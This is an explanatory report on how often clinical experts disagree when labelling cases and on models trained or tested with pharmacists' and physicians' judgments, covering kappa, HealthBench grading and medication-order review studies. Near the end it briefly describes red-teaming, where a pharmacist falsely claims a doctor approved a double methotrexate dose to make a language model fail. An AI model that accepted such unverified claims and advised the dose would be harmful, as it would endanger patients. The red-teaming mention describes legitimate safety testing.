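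Blind review also leaves two problems unsolved. Reviewers who share a mistaken habit will make the same mistake whether or not they see the model's output, and a blind opinion cannot establish what would have happened to a patient without treatment. Randomly withholding treatment would answer that question for research, but no hospital could let a daily methotrexate order through to find out whether the patient survives.

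## Agreement studies: how often experts disagree

A blind second opinion shows how far a model departs from one reviewer's judgment. That departure matters more if another reviewer would have judged the case the same way. To measure how often experts agree, researchers have several of them judge the same cases independently and count how often their answers match.

### Kappa and chance agreement

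Suppose two pharmacists review the same 1,000 orders and each flags 50. If they give the same answer on 900 orders, their raw agreement is 90%, but they never flagged the same order, because the 100 orders they disagree on must include all 50 that each pharmacist flagged.

Raw agreement hides this because two people who pass nearly everything will usually agree, however carelessly they work. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

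κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both pharmacists passed 95% of orders at random, they would both pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% and both flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%. With observed agreement of 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

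Kappa's weakness is that it depends heavily on how common each answer is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two specialists who examined dogs' eyes to decide whether the dogs should breed. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the eyes passed. When the researchers altered the data so that about half of the eyes passed, with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. A hospital where 1% of orders are wrong should therefore not compare its kappa directly with one from a study where half the cases were errors.

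Kowalska and colleagues suggest also reporting agreement on each answer separately. For flags, this is twice the number of orders that both reviewers flagged, divided by the total number of flags from both reviewers. The dog specialists reached 94% for "pass" and 22% for "fail". The two pharmacists would reach 95% for unflagged orders and 0% for flags, and the figure for flags would be the most useful to a hospital worried about missed overdoses.

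Kappa can be negative even when experts are not at odds. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients, and their kappa was −0.06, largely because most of their preferences favoured the same simulator.

### Physicians grading health answers

A much larger sample comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how language models answer health questions, in which physicians judged whether an answer met a given criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. They covered 29,511 cases, each made up of a conversation, an answer and one of 34 criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and two graders doing so at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases, so the observed disagreement implies a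 kappa a little under 0.4.

Borgohain and Mariathas then split the variance of the labels (how much they differ) by source. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4%, so few physicians were much stricter or more lenient overall than their colleagues. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, because answers meet some criteria more often than others. Neither accounted for the remaining 81.8%.

Some of this remainder, which Borgohain and Mariathas treat as disagreement over particular cases, reflects differences in quality between answers. Their statistical model has no term for the individual case, so the remainder includes variation that arises when both graders agree that one answer met a criterion and another did not. A rough calculation separates the two. With yes-or-no labels, the variance between two graders of the same case is half their rate of disagreement, or about 0.11, and the total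 variance is 0.18. Differences between graders therefore make up about 60% of the total, and differences between answers account for a little over 20 percentage points of the remainder.

Most attempts to explain the disagreement failed. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A program that used simple features, such as answer length, picked out disputed cases only slightly better than chance.

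Missing information was the clearest lead. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved.

| Uncertainty in the question | Disputed cases | Odds of disagreement, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds are the number of disputed cases divided by the number of undisputed ones. The result suggests that a developer can reduce disagreement by writing fuller cases, but probably not by much, since the tags explained only about 3% of the variation. The comparison doesn't adjust for the criterion, so part of the gap may come from criteria that were harder to grade.

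### What two graders cannot show

In 94.1% of the HealthBench cases, exactly two physicians graded the answer. When the two disagree, their grades alone don't show which view is the minority one among physicians, or how small that minority is.

The rate at which two graders disagree doesn't show how disagreement is distributed across cases. If 13% of physicians dissented from the rest on every case, two randomly chosen graders would disagree about 22.5% of the time. The rate would be the same if physicians were evenly divided on 45% of cases and unanimous on the other 55%. A few more graders would usually outvote the dissenter in the first situation, but would keep splitting in the second. Agreement between two graders is also weak evidence of consensus, because they would still agree half the time on a question that divides physicians evenly.

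No physician graded the same case twice, so the data cannot show whether a physician who dissented would do so again a week later. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, abnormal cells that are not cancer, the same pathologist's two readings agreed only 53% of the time. If physicians grading chatbots were similarly inconsistent, much of their disagreement would come from variation in each physician's own grading rather than from differences of opinion between physicians.

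### Three psychiatrists and a rubric

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four language models gave to invented messages about mental health. The messages covered conditions from ADHD to psychosis and varied in severity and in how openly the writer described the symptoms. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together practising with the rubric and discussing their differences. Each then rated every answer alone on eight items, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had produced it.

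The main statistic was the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters or random error. Jafari and colleagues call values below 0.40 poor, and all eight items scored below that threshold.

| Item | ICC | Mean rating, A | Mean rating, B | Mean rating, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
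| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Part of the reason may be the same problem that affects kappa. The harm ratings cluster near the safe end of the scale, so the answers differed little, and small disagreements between raters could obscure those differences. The typical deviation was about half a point, with 0.60 for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for answers about ADHD, so the psychiatrists disagreed somewhat more where mistakes are more dangerous.

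Jafari and colleagues argue that the disagreement reflects different clinical outlooks. It was not random, since A's rating was higher than C's in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. In interviews after the ratings, A's first concern was whether an answer could hurt someone, B's was whether the person would go on to seek help, and C stressed cultural context. B remarked, "There's no blood test for a good response." On Jafari and colleagues' account, more discussion would only force someone to give up a considered position, and an average would represent nobody's judgment.

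The ratings support the idea that the three raters differ consistently, but they fit this explanation less well. On the boundaries item, a 4 means that the answer clearly states the model's role, and a 2 means that it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A gave a 4. Both could check whether an answer contained a disclaimer, so at least one of them was not applying the rubric as written. They could have settled that by discussion without either of them changing their philosophy.

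The harm items raise a similar doubt. Jafari and colleagues read C's high scores as a sign that C saw more danger, but their rubric defines 5 as "no foreseeable harm". Either C thought the answers were safer than the others did, which doesn't fit the outlook Jafari and colleagues describe, or C used the scale backwards by mistake.

Psychiatrists can agree closely when the task is narrower. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists sorted online posts into four levels of suicide risk. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was between 0.94 and 0.96 for each pair. No two labels for the same post were more than one level apart, but agreement was measured on only 20 posts.

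### Whether the two studies conflict

The psychiatrists' scores depended heavily on who gave them, while the choice of physician seemed to matter little in HealthBench, but the two studies mostly measure different things. The 2.4% in HealthBench reflects differences in physicians' general strictness, averaged over all criteria. A grader like C, who was harsh about disclaimers and generous about harm, could come out as average. When Borgohain and Mariathas let each physician's strictness vary by criterion, this variation accounted for about 8% of all variance, roughly half of what had been attributed to the criterion and more than three times the share due to general strictness.

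The tasks also differed. HealthBench physicians gave a yes or no on a specific criterion, while the psychiatrists rated broad qualities such as empathy on a five-point scale, which leaves more room for personal standards. One unusual rater also has far more influence in a group of three than in a group of 186.

The two studies give competing explanations for disagreement, one based on missing information and the other on outlook. But the psychiatrists also lacked information. They saw a single message from an unknown person, and each may have imagined a different patient. Neither study supplied the missing facts to see whether the disagreement would disappear.

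### Disagreement when the facts are fixed

For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 dilemmas that state the patient's wishes and offer two defensible options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. Twenty-five physicians each chose an option in every case. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.244. In 24 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the votes.

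All the physicians had the same facts and none could ask for more, so missing information is unlikely to explain most of this disagreement. The researchers chose the cases because they were dilemmas, so the result does not show how common dilemmas are in practice.

Chandak and colleagues also had eight physicians tag whether each option promoted, violated or was neutral towards four values: the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and justice. Pairs of physicians agreed on 59% of the tags. In 83% of the disagreements one physician had chosen "neutral", so in only about 7% of all the paired tags had one physician chosen "promoted" and the other "violated". The physicians contradicted each other far more often about which option to choose.

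This need not contradict the HealthBench finding that real medical uncertainty had no effect. Physicians may agree that an answer should admit the evidence is unclear and still choose different treatments when they have to decide.

It can be hard to tell whether experts disagree because facts are missing or because their outlooks differ. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026), two lung cancer specialists judged whether the information in 50 invented cases supported a proposed drug. They agreed on 34 (a kappa of 0.553). Of the 16 disputes, 15 concerned whether the case contained enough information or whether an acceptable treatment was the best one. In seven of them, one specialist insisted on knowing the patient's general fitness and earlier treatment, as the study's definitions required, while the other was satisfied with the genetic findings. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026)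 reports the same pattern for two psychiatrists, who mostly disagreed about whether a patient's notes were enough for a diagnosis. Adding an "insufficient information" label therefore helps only if the experts also agree on how much information is enough.

### Agreement on exam questions

Experts agree more when a question has a known answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark language models' answers to questions from a German collection of medical flashcards. On the 200 questions that all ten marked, pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of the answers, with an average kappa of 0.612. They agreed much less about how hard the questions were. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, was 0.208 for difficulty and 0.598 for correctness.

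The physicians could see the flashcard's answer while marking, so some of their agreement may come from following it. If a flashcard were out of date, they might all mark the same correct answer as wrong.

For the other 3,600 questions, two physicians marked each answer, and the same tenth physician voted whenever there was no majority. This settled 2,537 of the 2,770 open labels. When the two were split, the tenth physician's vote decided the label. About 14% of the labels in this part of the benchmark therefore depend on one person, and any peculiarity in that person's judgment affects them all.

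### From different labels to different models

A model trained on one expert's labels may also learn that expert's habits. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) used grades that 11 intensive care consultants in Glasgow had given to the same 60 patient records. The grades ran from A (stable) to E (severely unstable) and were based on six measurements, including heart rate, blood pressure and the doses of two drugs. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades, then ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a Swiss hospital. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, and the highest was only 0.48.

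The difference between two of the consultants carried over to their models. One had graded 10% of the Glasgow records as E, and that consultant's model gave an E to 11.2% of the Swiss records. For the other consultant, the figures were 1.7% and 1.5%.

The divergence may not come entirely from the consultants' opinions. Sixty examples are very few, so two models trained on the same consultant's grades from different days might also have diverged. The study had no such repeated grades to compare.

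Combining everyone's labels did not solve the problem. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.25 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, while one trained on the vote of only those consultants whose grades a model could reproduce well scored 0.44. The restriction probably removed some careless grading, but it could also remove an expert whose sound reasoning is too subtle for a simple model to learn. In one later test, using five hours of data per patient, the restricted vote was only slightly better.

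### Inconsistency, outlook and shared bias

| Source of the problem | How a team can detect it | What happens when the team averages more reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Random inconsistency | The same reviewer judges the same case twice | It shrinks |
| A stable difference of outlook | Reviewers differ in the same direction on many similar cases | The result depends on who is on the panel |
| A bias that all the reviewers share | The team compares labels with outcomes, or with reviewers from elsewhere | It stays |

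Kappa, alpha and the ICC all compare reviewers' judgments with each other, so a shared mistake counts as agreement. Higher agreement can even be a bad sign if a training session has taught the reviewers the same mistake.

The intensive care study contains a likely example of shared bias. In the Swiss records, half of the patients left intensive care alive within the hour and half died within the hour. The researchers counted an A as a prediction of discharge and an E as a prediction of death. One consultant's model recognised only 337 of 1,300 discharges and 229 of 1,300 deaths. Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest that the consultants tended to avoid the extreme grades and that the models learned to do the same. If all 11 consultants had avoided E equally, they would have agreed more, but their models would have been no better at recognising dying patients.

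Comparing the grades with patient outcomes showed a weakness that measuring agreement could not, though its cause is less certain. The consultants graded how ill the patients were at that moment and were not asked to predict death within the hour, so some of the middle grades may have been right for that task.

### Consensus labels or recorded dissent

Developers have a good case for using a single agreed label when most disputes between experts are trivial. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts answered questions about patients with a blood cancer, and their answers matched directly on 326 of 500. Among the disputes that went to adjudication, 39.2% were equivalent answers and 36.4% were clinically insignificant. Only 8.4% were clinically significant, so preserving all the disagreements would mostly teach a model that experts phrase things differently.

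Averaging also makes scores more reproducible. In the psychiatrists' study, the overall ICC was 0.269 for a single rater and 0.525 for the average of three. By the Spearman-Brown formula, it would take nine psychiatrists to reach 0.75, the level that Jafari and colleagues call excellent, and 32 to reach it on the boundaries item. Few projects could afford that many. A panel with more psychiatrists who shared C's standards would also give reproducible scores, but they would be lower.

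The case for keeping dissenting answers is strongest where informed experts choose differently. If a benchmark stores only the majority's answer, a model's answer is scored as wrong even when a large minority of physicians would agree with it. A model trained on the majority's answer may also give more uniform recommendations than physicians do. When Chandak and colleagues put each dilemma to language models ten times, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82% of cases, and its answers varied no more on the cases that divided physicians. Patients who consult the same model therefore mostly hear one view, even on questions where they can hear different views from different doctors.

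Dissent can also be a mistake, as the disclaimer ratings suggest, so keeping every label does not mean giving each one equal weight. It is probably most sensible to store every reviewer's original answer with a short reason and decide afterwards how to use it. Storage costs almost nothing, and the team can still compute a consensus from the stored answers.

What the team should do depends on why the experts disagree. If two pharmacists disagree about a methotrexate order because one overlooked a cancer diagnosis, the team should correct the label. If the diagnosis is missing from the record, the team should obtain it or mark the case as unanswerable. If both pharmacists know all the facts but weigh a risk differently, the team can keep the split as the label.

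## Tests of models trained on or judged by pharmacists' decisions

Pharmacists produce most of their labels as a by-product of reviewing orders, usually alone and quickly. How useful these labels are to a developer depends on what the pharmacists checked and how much of it they wrote down.

### What a check leaves behind

There is no standard list of what a pharmacist should check in an order, so Ojha, Anderson and colleagues had to draw one up before they could automate part of the review at the Mayo Clinic, a group of American hospitals (*Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system*). Their experts chose the drug's form, route, dose and frequency; the patient's allergies and laboratory values; duplicate treatments; interactions with other drugs; and other reasons the drug might be unsafe for that patient. Pharmacists spent a median of 10 seconds on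 an order for the ten common drugs in the study. That may be enough for a routine laxative, but the record of an approval doesn't show whether the pharmacist considered every item or only glanced at the dose.

| Trace | Value as a label | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Weak evidence that the order was correct | The pharmacist may have overlooked an error |
| Intervention code | Good evidence of a problem, with its type | Some codes have nothing to do with the patient's safety |
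| Changed or cancelled order | Shows which version the staff preferred | Many changes are minor |
| Free-text note | Gives the reason | Somebody has to sort the notes into categories |

The codes need sorting before anyone trains a model on them. *Descriptive Analysis of Inpatient Pharmacist Interventions at a Tertiary Care Military Hospital* lists "availability" and "wrong order" among the non-clinical codes in the Saudi hospital's records. "Wrong order" meant that a doctor had entered an intravenous drug in the section for oral drugs, or the reverse. A model trained on all the codes would partly learn to predict stock shortages and data-entry errors.

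A prescription without an intervention may never have reached a pharmacist. In *Resolution rate of prescribing errors after advice from a specialised hospital pharmacist*, pharmacy technicians passed only 1,914 of 145,574 prescriptions (1.3%) to a hospital pharmacist. The pharmacists found 448 errors, and their advice led to a correction in 392 of the 417 cases that the researchers could follow up. The interventions at this hospital would therefore make good labels for prescribing errors, but no pharmacist assessed the other 143,660 prescriptions.

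### Unusual orders at a Montreal hospital

A team can avoid these gaps by asking pharmacists to rate every order. Hogue, Chen and colleagues (2020) did this at CHU Sainte-Justine, a mother-and-child hospital in Montreal, in *Comparison of pharmacist evaluation of medication orders with predictions*. Their model was unsupervised, so it learned from past orders without labels. It compresses a patient's list of drugs into a few numbers and then rebuilds the list from them. The model flags a drug as unusual if it rebuilds that drug badly, because this means the drug seldom appears with the others on the list.

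From April to August 2020, 25 pharmacists rated 12,471 orders as typical or atypical before they saw the model's predictions.

| Pharmacist's rating | Model | Orders | Per 1,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical | Flagged | 166 | 13.3 |
| Atypical | Passed | 465 | 37.3 |
| Typical | Flagged | 304 | 24.4 |
| Typical | Passed | 11,536 | 925.0 |

The pharmacists agreed with 35% of the model's flags (its precision), and the model flagged 26% of the atypical orders (its recall). Its specificity was 97%, but a model that never flagged anything would have reached 100%.

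The labels may be partly at fault. A few pharmacists said they might have rated whether an order was appropriate instead of whether it was unusual. The two can differ greatly, since a rare drug may be right for a rare disease, and a poor choice looks typical if everybody makes it. *An application of machine learning to assist medication order review by pharmacists*, by Thibault and Lebel, had also found low agreement (a kappa of 0.283) when pharmacists at the same hospital rated 20 orders on an earlier model's task. The 2020 study allowed only one evaluation per patient, so it can't show how often a second pharmacist would have agreed with the model.

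The model did better at judging a patient's whole list of drugs, which counted as atypical if any order on it was atypical. It flagged 75% of the atypical lists, with a precision of 49%. This task is easier because the model doesn't have to identify which order is atypical.

After seeing the model's prediction for each list, the pharmacists said whether they agreed with it, and their agreement rose from 80% to 87%. The net gain in agreement was 68 lists among those the model had flagged and 28 among those it had passed. The predictions may have alerted the pharmacists to something they had overlooked, or the pharmacists may have deferred to the model, so the blind ratings are the safer test.

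The pharmacists liked the model better than these results would suggest. *Pharmacists’ perceptions of a machine learning model* (2021), the journal version of the study, reports that they considered it a useful screening tool. In focus groups, they found it helpful for deciding which patients to look at first and for spotting errors in a drug's form. Nine of the 15 participants preferred the predictions for single orders, not knowing they were the less accurate ones. They did not trust those predictions but were happy to have them as a safeguard. That safeguard only helps if pharmacists keep checking everything else as carefully as before, because about three quarters of the atypical orders were missed.

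### Models trained on recorded interventions

In *Predicting inpatient pharmacy order interventions using provider action data*, Balestra, Chen and colleagues trained a model on what pharmacists had done in a New York hospital system. They used 181,407 orders from two weeks in July 2017. Doctors often submit several orders at once, so the researchers grouped the orders into 36,585 batches, of which 2,054 (5.6%) contained at least one order that led to an intervention.

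The model's inputs were the prescriber's behaviour in the preceding hour, such as how many patients' records they had opened and how many workstations they had used, and facts about the batch and the prescriber's job. They included almost nothing about the patient. The strongest predictor was whether the prescriber was a resident, a doctor still in specialist training. Another predictor was the number of drugs carried over from an earlier list. Busy doctors may renew these drugs without much thought.

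The model reached an AUROC (another name for AUC) of 0.91 but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.44. The figures differ so much because problems are rare. This lowers precision but doesn't affect AUROC, which is based on comparing one problem batch with one harmless batch at a time. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flagged 77% of the problem batches in the test data and 12% of the harmless ones. But there were 16 harmless batches for every problem batch, so the model raised 606 false flags and 242 correct ones, a precision of 29%. If half of all batches had been problems, precision would have been 87%.

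Random guessing scores 0.5 on AUROC but only about 0.06 on the precision-recall measure, because about 6% of batches had a problem. A precision-recall score of 0.44 is therefore much better than chance, although it still means many false flags.

| Threshold | Problem batches flagged | Problem batches missed | False flags | Share of batches left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.076 | 312 | 2 | 3,241 | 35% |
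| 0.5 | 242 | 72 | 606 | 85% |
| 0.83 | 130 | 184 | 120 | 95% |

Balestra and colleagues favour the lowest threshold, because pharmacists already look at every order and would save time if they could give a third of the batches low priority. Doctors would not tolerate so many false flags. The result needs repeating elsewhere, since a random forest, a closely related method, reached an AUROC of only 0.58 on the same data. New residents also start in July, which may have made their orders unusually easy to pick out.

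Johns, Guendouz and colleagues (2025) had far more data, with 2,059,847 prescription lines from four years at the University Hospital of Strasbourg. Pharmacists had intervened on 260,611 of them (12.7%), each time writing the doctor a short comment that explained the problem and suggested a change. The researchers removed interventions they considered clinically irrelevant, such as those about drugs the hospital does not stock. They then labelled each line 1 for "intervention" or 0 for "none", so a dangerous overdose and a minor change of route received the same label.

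The paper's better model had a recall of 46%, a precision of 80% and a specificity of 97%. Its precision would probably be lower in everyday use. The paper states in one place that the test data kept their natural proportions, but in another that the results come from oversampled data, in which interventions are more common than in reality. The reported figures fit a test set with about 21% interventions. At the true rate of 12.7%, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 69%. Out of 1,000 lines, the model would catch 58 of 127 interventions and wrongly flag 26 other lines.

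The paper also reports a threshold at which the model reaches 98% sensitivity and 95% specificity. This cannot be right, because those figures would require an AUC of at least 0.93, and the model's AUC was 0.83.

Pharmacists intervened on 16.9% of lines in traumatology and 7.3% in geriatrics, and the hospital department was among the model's most important inputs. Prescribing may be worse in traumatology, or the pharmacists there may intervene more readily. A model trained on these labels cannot separate these two explanations, so it may give an order a low score just because the order comes from a ward where pharmacists seldom object.

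None of the three models received dosing frequency as an input, so, other things being equal, they could not distinguish 15 mg of methotrexate a day from 15 mg a week. More labels would not help with this error unless frequency was added as an input.

### A rule-based review of ten common drugs

Ojha and colleagues' system did check frequency, since it consisted of rules pharmacists wrote. It covered ten drugs the hospitals order very often, including paracetamol, several laxatives and potassium chloride. For five days in April 2022, the rules ran unseen while pharmacists reviewed the same 13,404 orders.

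The rules passed 7,388 of the 13,133 orders that pharmacists approved, or 56%. They also passed 105 of the 271 that pharmacists rejected or changed, or that somebody cancelled after a pharmacist had opened them. Pharmacists had approved 98.6% of the orders that the rules passed, but they approved 98.0% of all the orders, so a system that passed everything would have scored almost as well. The rules did separate the orders to some extent, since 1.4% of those that passed were rejected, changed or cancelled, compared with 2.8% of those that failed.

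The researchers read the patients' charts for all 105 apparent misses and found no significant safety concern. In 51 cases, the order failed the pharmacist's review because of a scheduling change. In another 19, the pharmacist and the rules had both noticed a duplicate order but kept different copies. A developer who had labelled every changed order as dangerous would have been wrong in most of these cases.

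The researchers did not examine the charts for the 7,388 orders that both the rules and the pharmacists passed, so an error that both missed would have counted as a success. The comparison can show that the rules would let through few of the orders that pharmacists stop, but a hospital considering dropping the pharmacist's check also needs to know which errors pharmacists miss.

### Near misses at Amazon Pharmacy

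Developers can also use pharmacists' approvals to train a model to write directions for patients. At Amazon Pharmacy, technicians turn a doctor's instructions into directions that a patient can follow, such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily", and a pharmacist then checks them. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, a system built to suggest these directions and prevent errors such as typing "daily" for a weekly dose of methotrexate.

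The team trained a small language model on 1,000 directions in which experts had marked parts such as the dose, route and frequency, and on artificial variations of those directions. Fixed rules then assemble the parts the model identifies into a sentence. If the frequency is missing, or a part conflicts with the pharmacy's drug database, the system suggests nothing and leaves the job to the technician.

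For comparison, the team trained a second language model on 1.5 million pairs of doctors' instructions and the directions that pharmacists had approved. On 1,200 test prescriptions, its suggestions contained 1.51 times as many potential near misses (errors caught before they reach the patient) as MEDIC's (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.31). But on the roughly 80% of prescriptions for which MEDIC made a suggestion, the second model had 0.58 times as many (0.33 to 0.92). Training on approved directions had apparently made it better at writing directions in ordinary cases, but could hardly teach it when to withhold a suggestion, because every example included a finished direction.

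Near misses involving directions fell by 33% (26% to 40%) when Amazon Pharmacy replaced its earlier software with MEDIC. The study compared periods before and after the switch, so other changes may have contributed. The measure is also ambiguous because it counts only the errors that pharmacists caught. Suppose technicians used to make 100 errors and pharmacists caught 90. Near misses would fall by a third, to 60, if technicians made only 67 errors and pharmacists caught the same share, or if technicians still made 100 errors and pharmacists caught only 60. The first explanation seems more likely because MEDIC's suggestions also did well in the expert review, but only an audit of approved directions could rule out the second.

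### Pharmacists working with a language model

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, had experts check the prescriptions that pharmacists passed as well as those they flagged. Two senior pharmacists independently judged 213 outpatient prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital, and a third settled disagreements. They found 62 inappropriate. Two junior pharmacists then reviewed the same prescriptions. For each prescription, one worked alone and the other used a language model, which ran on the hospital's own server and received the official package information for each drug.

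| | Inappropriate prescriptions caught (of 62) | Appropriate prescriptions wrongly flagged (of 151) |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 34 | 9 |
| Model alone | 62 | 15 |
| Pharmacist with model | 61 | 5 |

The pharmacists also took about half as long with the model, 1.12 minutes per prescription instead of 2.33. They dismissed 10 of the model's 15 false alarms but accepted the other five, and they dismissed one correct alert.

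The benefit may be smaller elsewhere. Both reviewers had only one or two years of experience, and a very high share of the prescriptions (29%) were inappropriate. At that rate, about 80% of the model's alerts were right, but only about 9% would be right if 1% of prescriptions were inappropriate. Most of the problems (51 of 67) were drugs that did not suit the recorded diagnosis, and some of these may have been gaps in the paperwork. The sample contained no dangerous drug interactions, so the study did not test whether the model would find one.

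### Orders that nobody changed

Developers who train models on pharmacists' interventions assume that every order without one was correct, which was often false in the Shanghai study. Junior pharmacists working alone passed 170 prescriptions, of which 28 (16%) were inappropriate. The senior reviewers also missed three, which they added to their list of 62 after reconsidering prescriptions that others had flagged.

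The number of problems pharmacists find also depends on how their work is organised. In *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control*, pharmacists at a Chinese centre for intravenous drugs rechecked prescriptions that software had already approved. They judged 0.24% improper under one way of working and 1.00% under another, with nearly 40,000 prescriptions in each group. If the two groups of prescriptions were similar, pharmacists working the first way missed about three quarters of the problems they would have found working the second way. Jeong and colleagues found errors in 5.3% to 12.9% of anticoagulant orders when pharmacists at two outside hospitals reviewed every order, far more than the 1.1% in the study's training data. However, the difference may be due to how those hospitals prescribe, and the 12.9% figure comes from only 31 orders.

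Pharmacists don't record every problem they notice. *Pharmaceutical interventions on prescriptions in Norwegian community and hospital pharmacies* warns that busy pharmacists may not document everything. In *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists*, each pharmacist had to review 60 prescriptions an hour, and the researchers consider some underreporting inevitable.

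The best evidence on the other side comes from *Implementation and evaluation of whole-course-based Internet Hospital Outpatient Pharmacy Services*. Pharmacists at a Chinese online hospital reviewed 552,121 prescriptions, and a second check at dispensing found only six mistakes in their reviews. The pharmacists had at first refused to approve 15% of the prescriptions, so they may well have left few errors behind. But the second check was a routine step in dispensing and probably did not repeat the whole review, so six is best treated as a minimum.

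Labelling every order without a recorded error as "correct" can mislabel few orders overall but most of the errors. If 26 of 1,000 orders are wrong and pharmacists record 11 of them, 98.5% of the "correct" labels are right, but 15 of the 26 errors are also labelled "correct". Those missed errors are the ones a hospital would most like a model to catch.

Such labels also distort the tests, as in the earlier example of unflagged payments. If a model finds an error that the pharmacist missed, the test counts it as a false flag. At Balestra and colleagues' lowest threshold, the model left 1,935 batches unflagged and seemed to miss problems in only 2 of them. If 1% of the other 1,933 contained a problem that nobody recorded, it would have missed about 21 in total. The distortion matters most when a hospital wants to use the model to decide which orders pharmacists can skip.

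Developers can treat an order without an intervention as unlabelled instead of correct, at least until someone has reviewed it again. Letting pharmacists mark a medication order as "unsure" would also help, since it would at least separate doubtful approvals from confident ones. In Lester (2023), *Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors*, eight pharmacists who advised on a tool for checking dispensed pills asked for accept, reject and unsure buttons.

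Many of these answers can still be recovered, unlike the outcomes missing from selective labels, because a second pharmacist can read an old order and its patient's record. It makes sense to start with the untouched orders that the model scores as riskiest, where errors are likely to be most common. The team also needs a random sample of the other untouched orders.

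## Developers' evaluations: clinicians who help train language models

Developers of language models cannot get their labels from routine reviews, because no hospital record shows what a good reply to a patient's question looks like. Instead, they recruit clinicians to judge answers. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot what to do after missing a weekly dose of methotrexate. Clinicians can contribute to the model's answer in five ways.

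- They can write an ideal answer. The developer then trains the model to make that answer, and others like it, more probable.
- They can rank several answers by quality, which gives the developer preferences for fitting a reward model.
- They can write a rubric, which might give points for stating that the dose is weekly and deduct points for advising a double dose.
- They can check the judge model, or automatic grader, that applies the rubric. Clinicians grade a sample of the same answers, and the developer counts how often the two agree.
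- They can try to make the model fail, which developers call red-teaming. A pharmacist might claim that a doctor has already approved a double dose. The developer can use any failure as a test case or as a training example.

A developer can use all five for training or only for testing, and companies are more open about testing. OpenAI has described its clinicians' work in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a project at the Chinese company Xunfei Healthcare, is more explicit about training.

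| Clinicians' work | Confirmed use in training | Confirmed use in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal answers | None; OpenAI collects them without stating that it trains on them | OpenAI compares them with models' answers |
| Ratings and rankings | None | OpenAI compares new models with old ones |
| Rubrics | Geng and colleagues train on rubrics that physicians helped to correct | OpenAI, Geng and colleagues |
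| Checks on a grader | Geng and colleagues check the grader that labels their training data | OpenAI |
| Red-teaming | None | OpenAI |

OpenAI confirms that it trains with detailed guides to good and bad behaviour, which it calls taxonomies. It has outside experts review these guides. It probably trains on some of the other material too, since it credits physicians' feedback with shaping ChatGPT's answers, but it has not said which material it uses.

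Developers can also use a test to guide training. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the medical model Cura 1T used feedback from HealthBench, OpenAI's public health test, to refine their training data and choose between versions of the model. Cura 1T's HealthBench scores are therefore weaker evidence of how well it would answer questions its developers had not tuned it for.

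### OpenAI's work with mental-health experts

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, gave 65% to 80% fewer undesired responses in sensitive conversations. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had helped OpenAI over the previous months. Each did at least one of the following: write ideal responses, analyse the model's responses, rate the safety of responses from different models, or give general advice.

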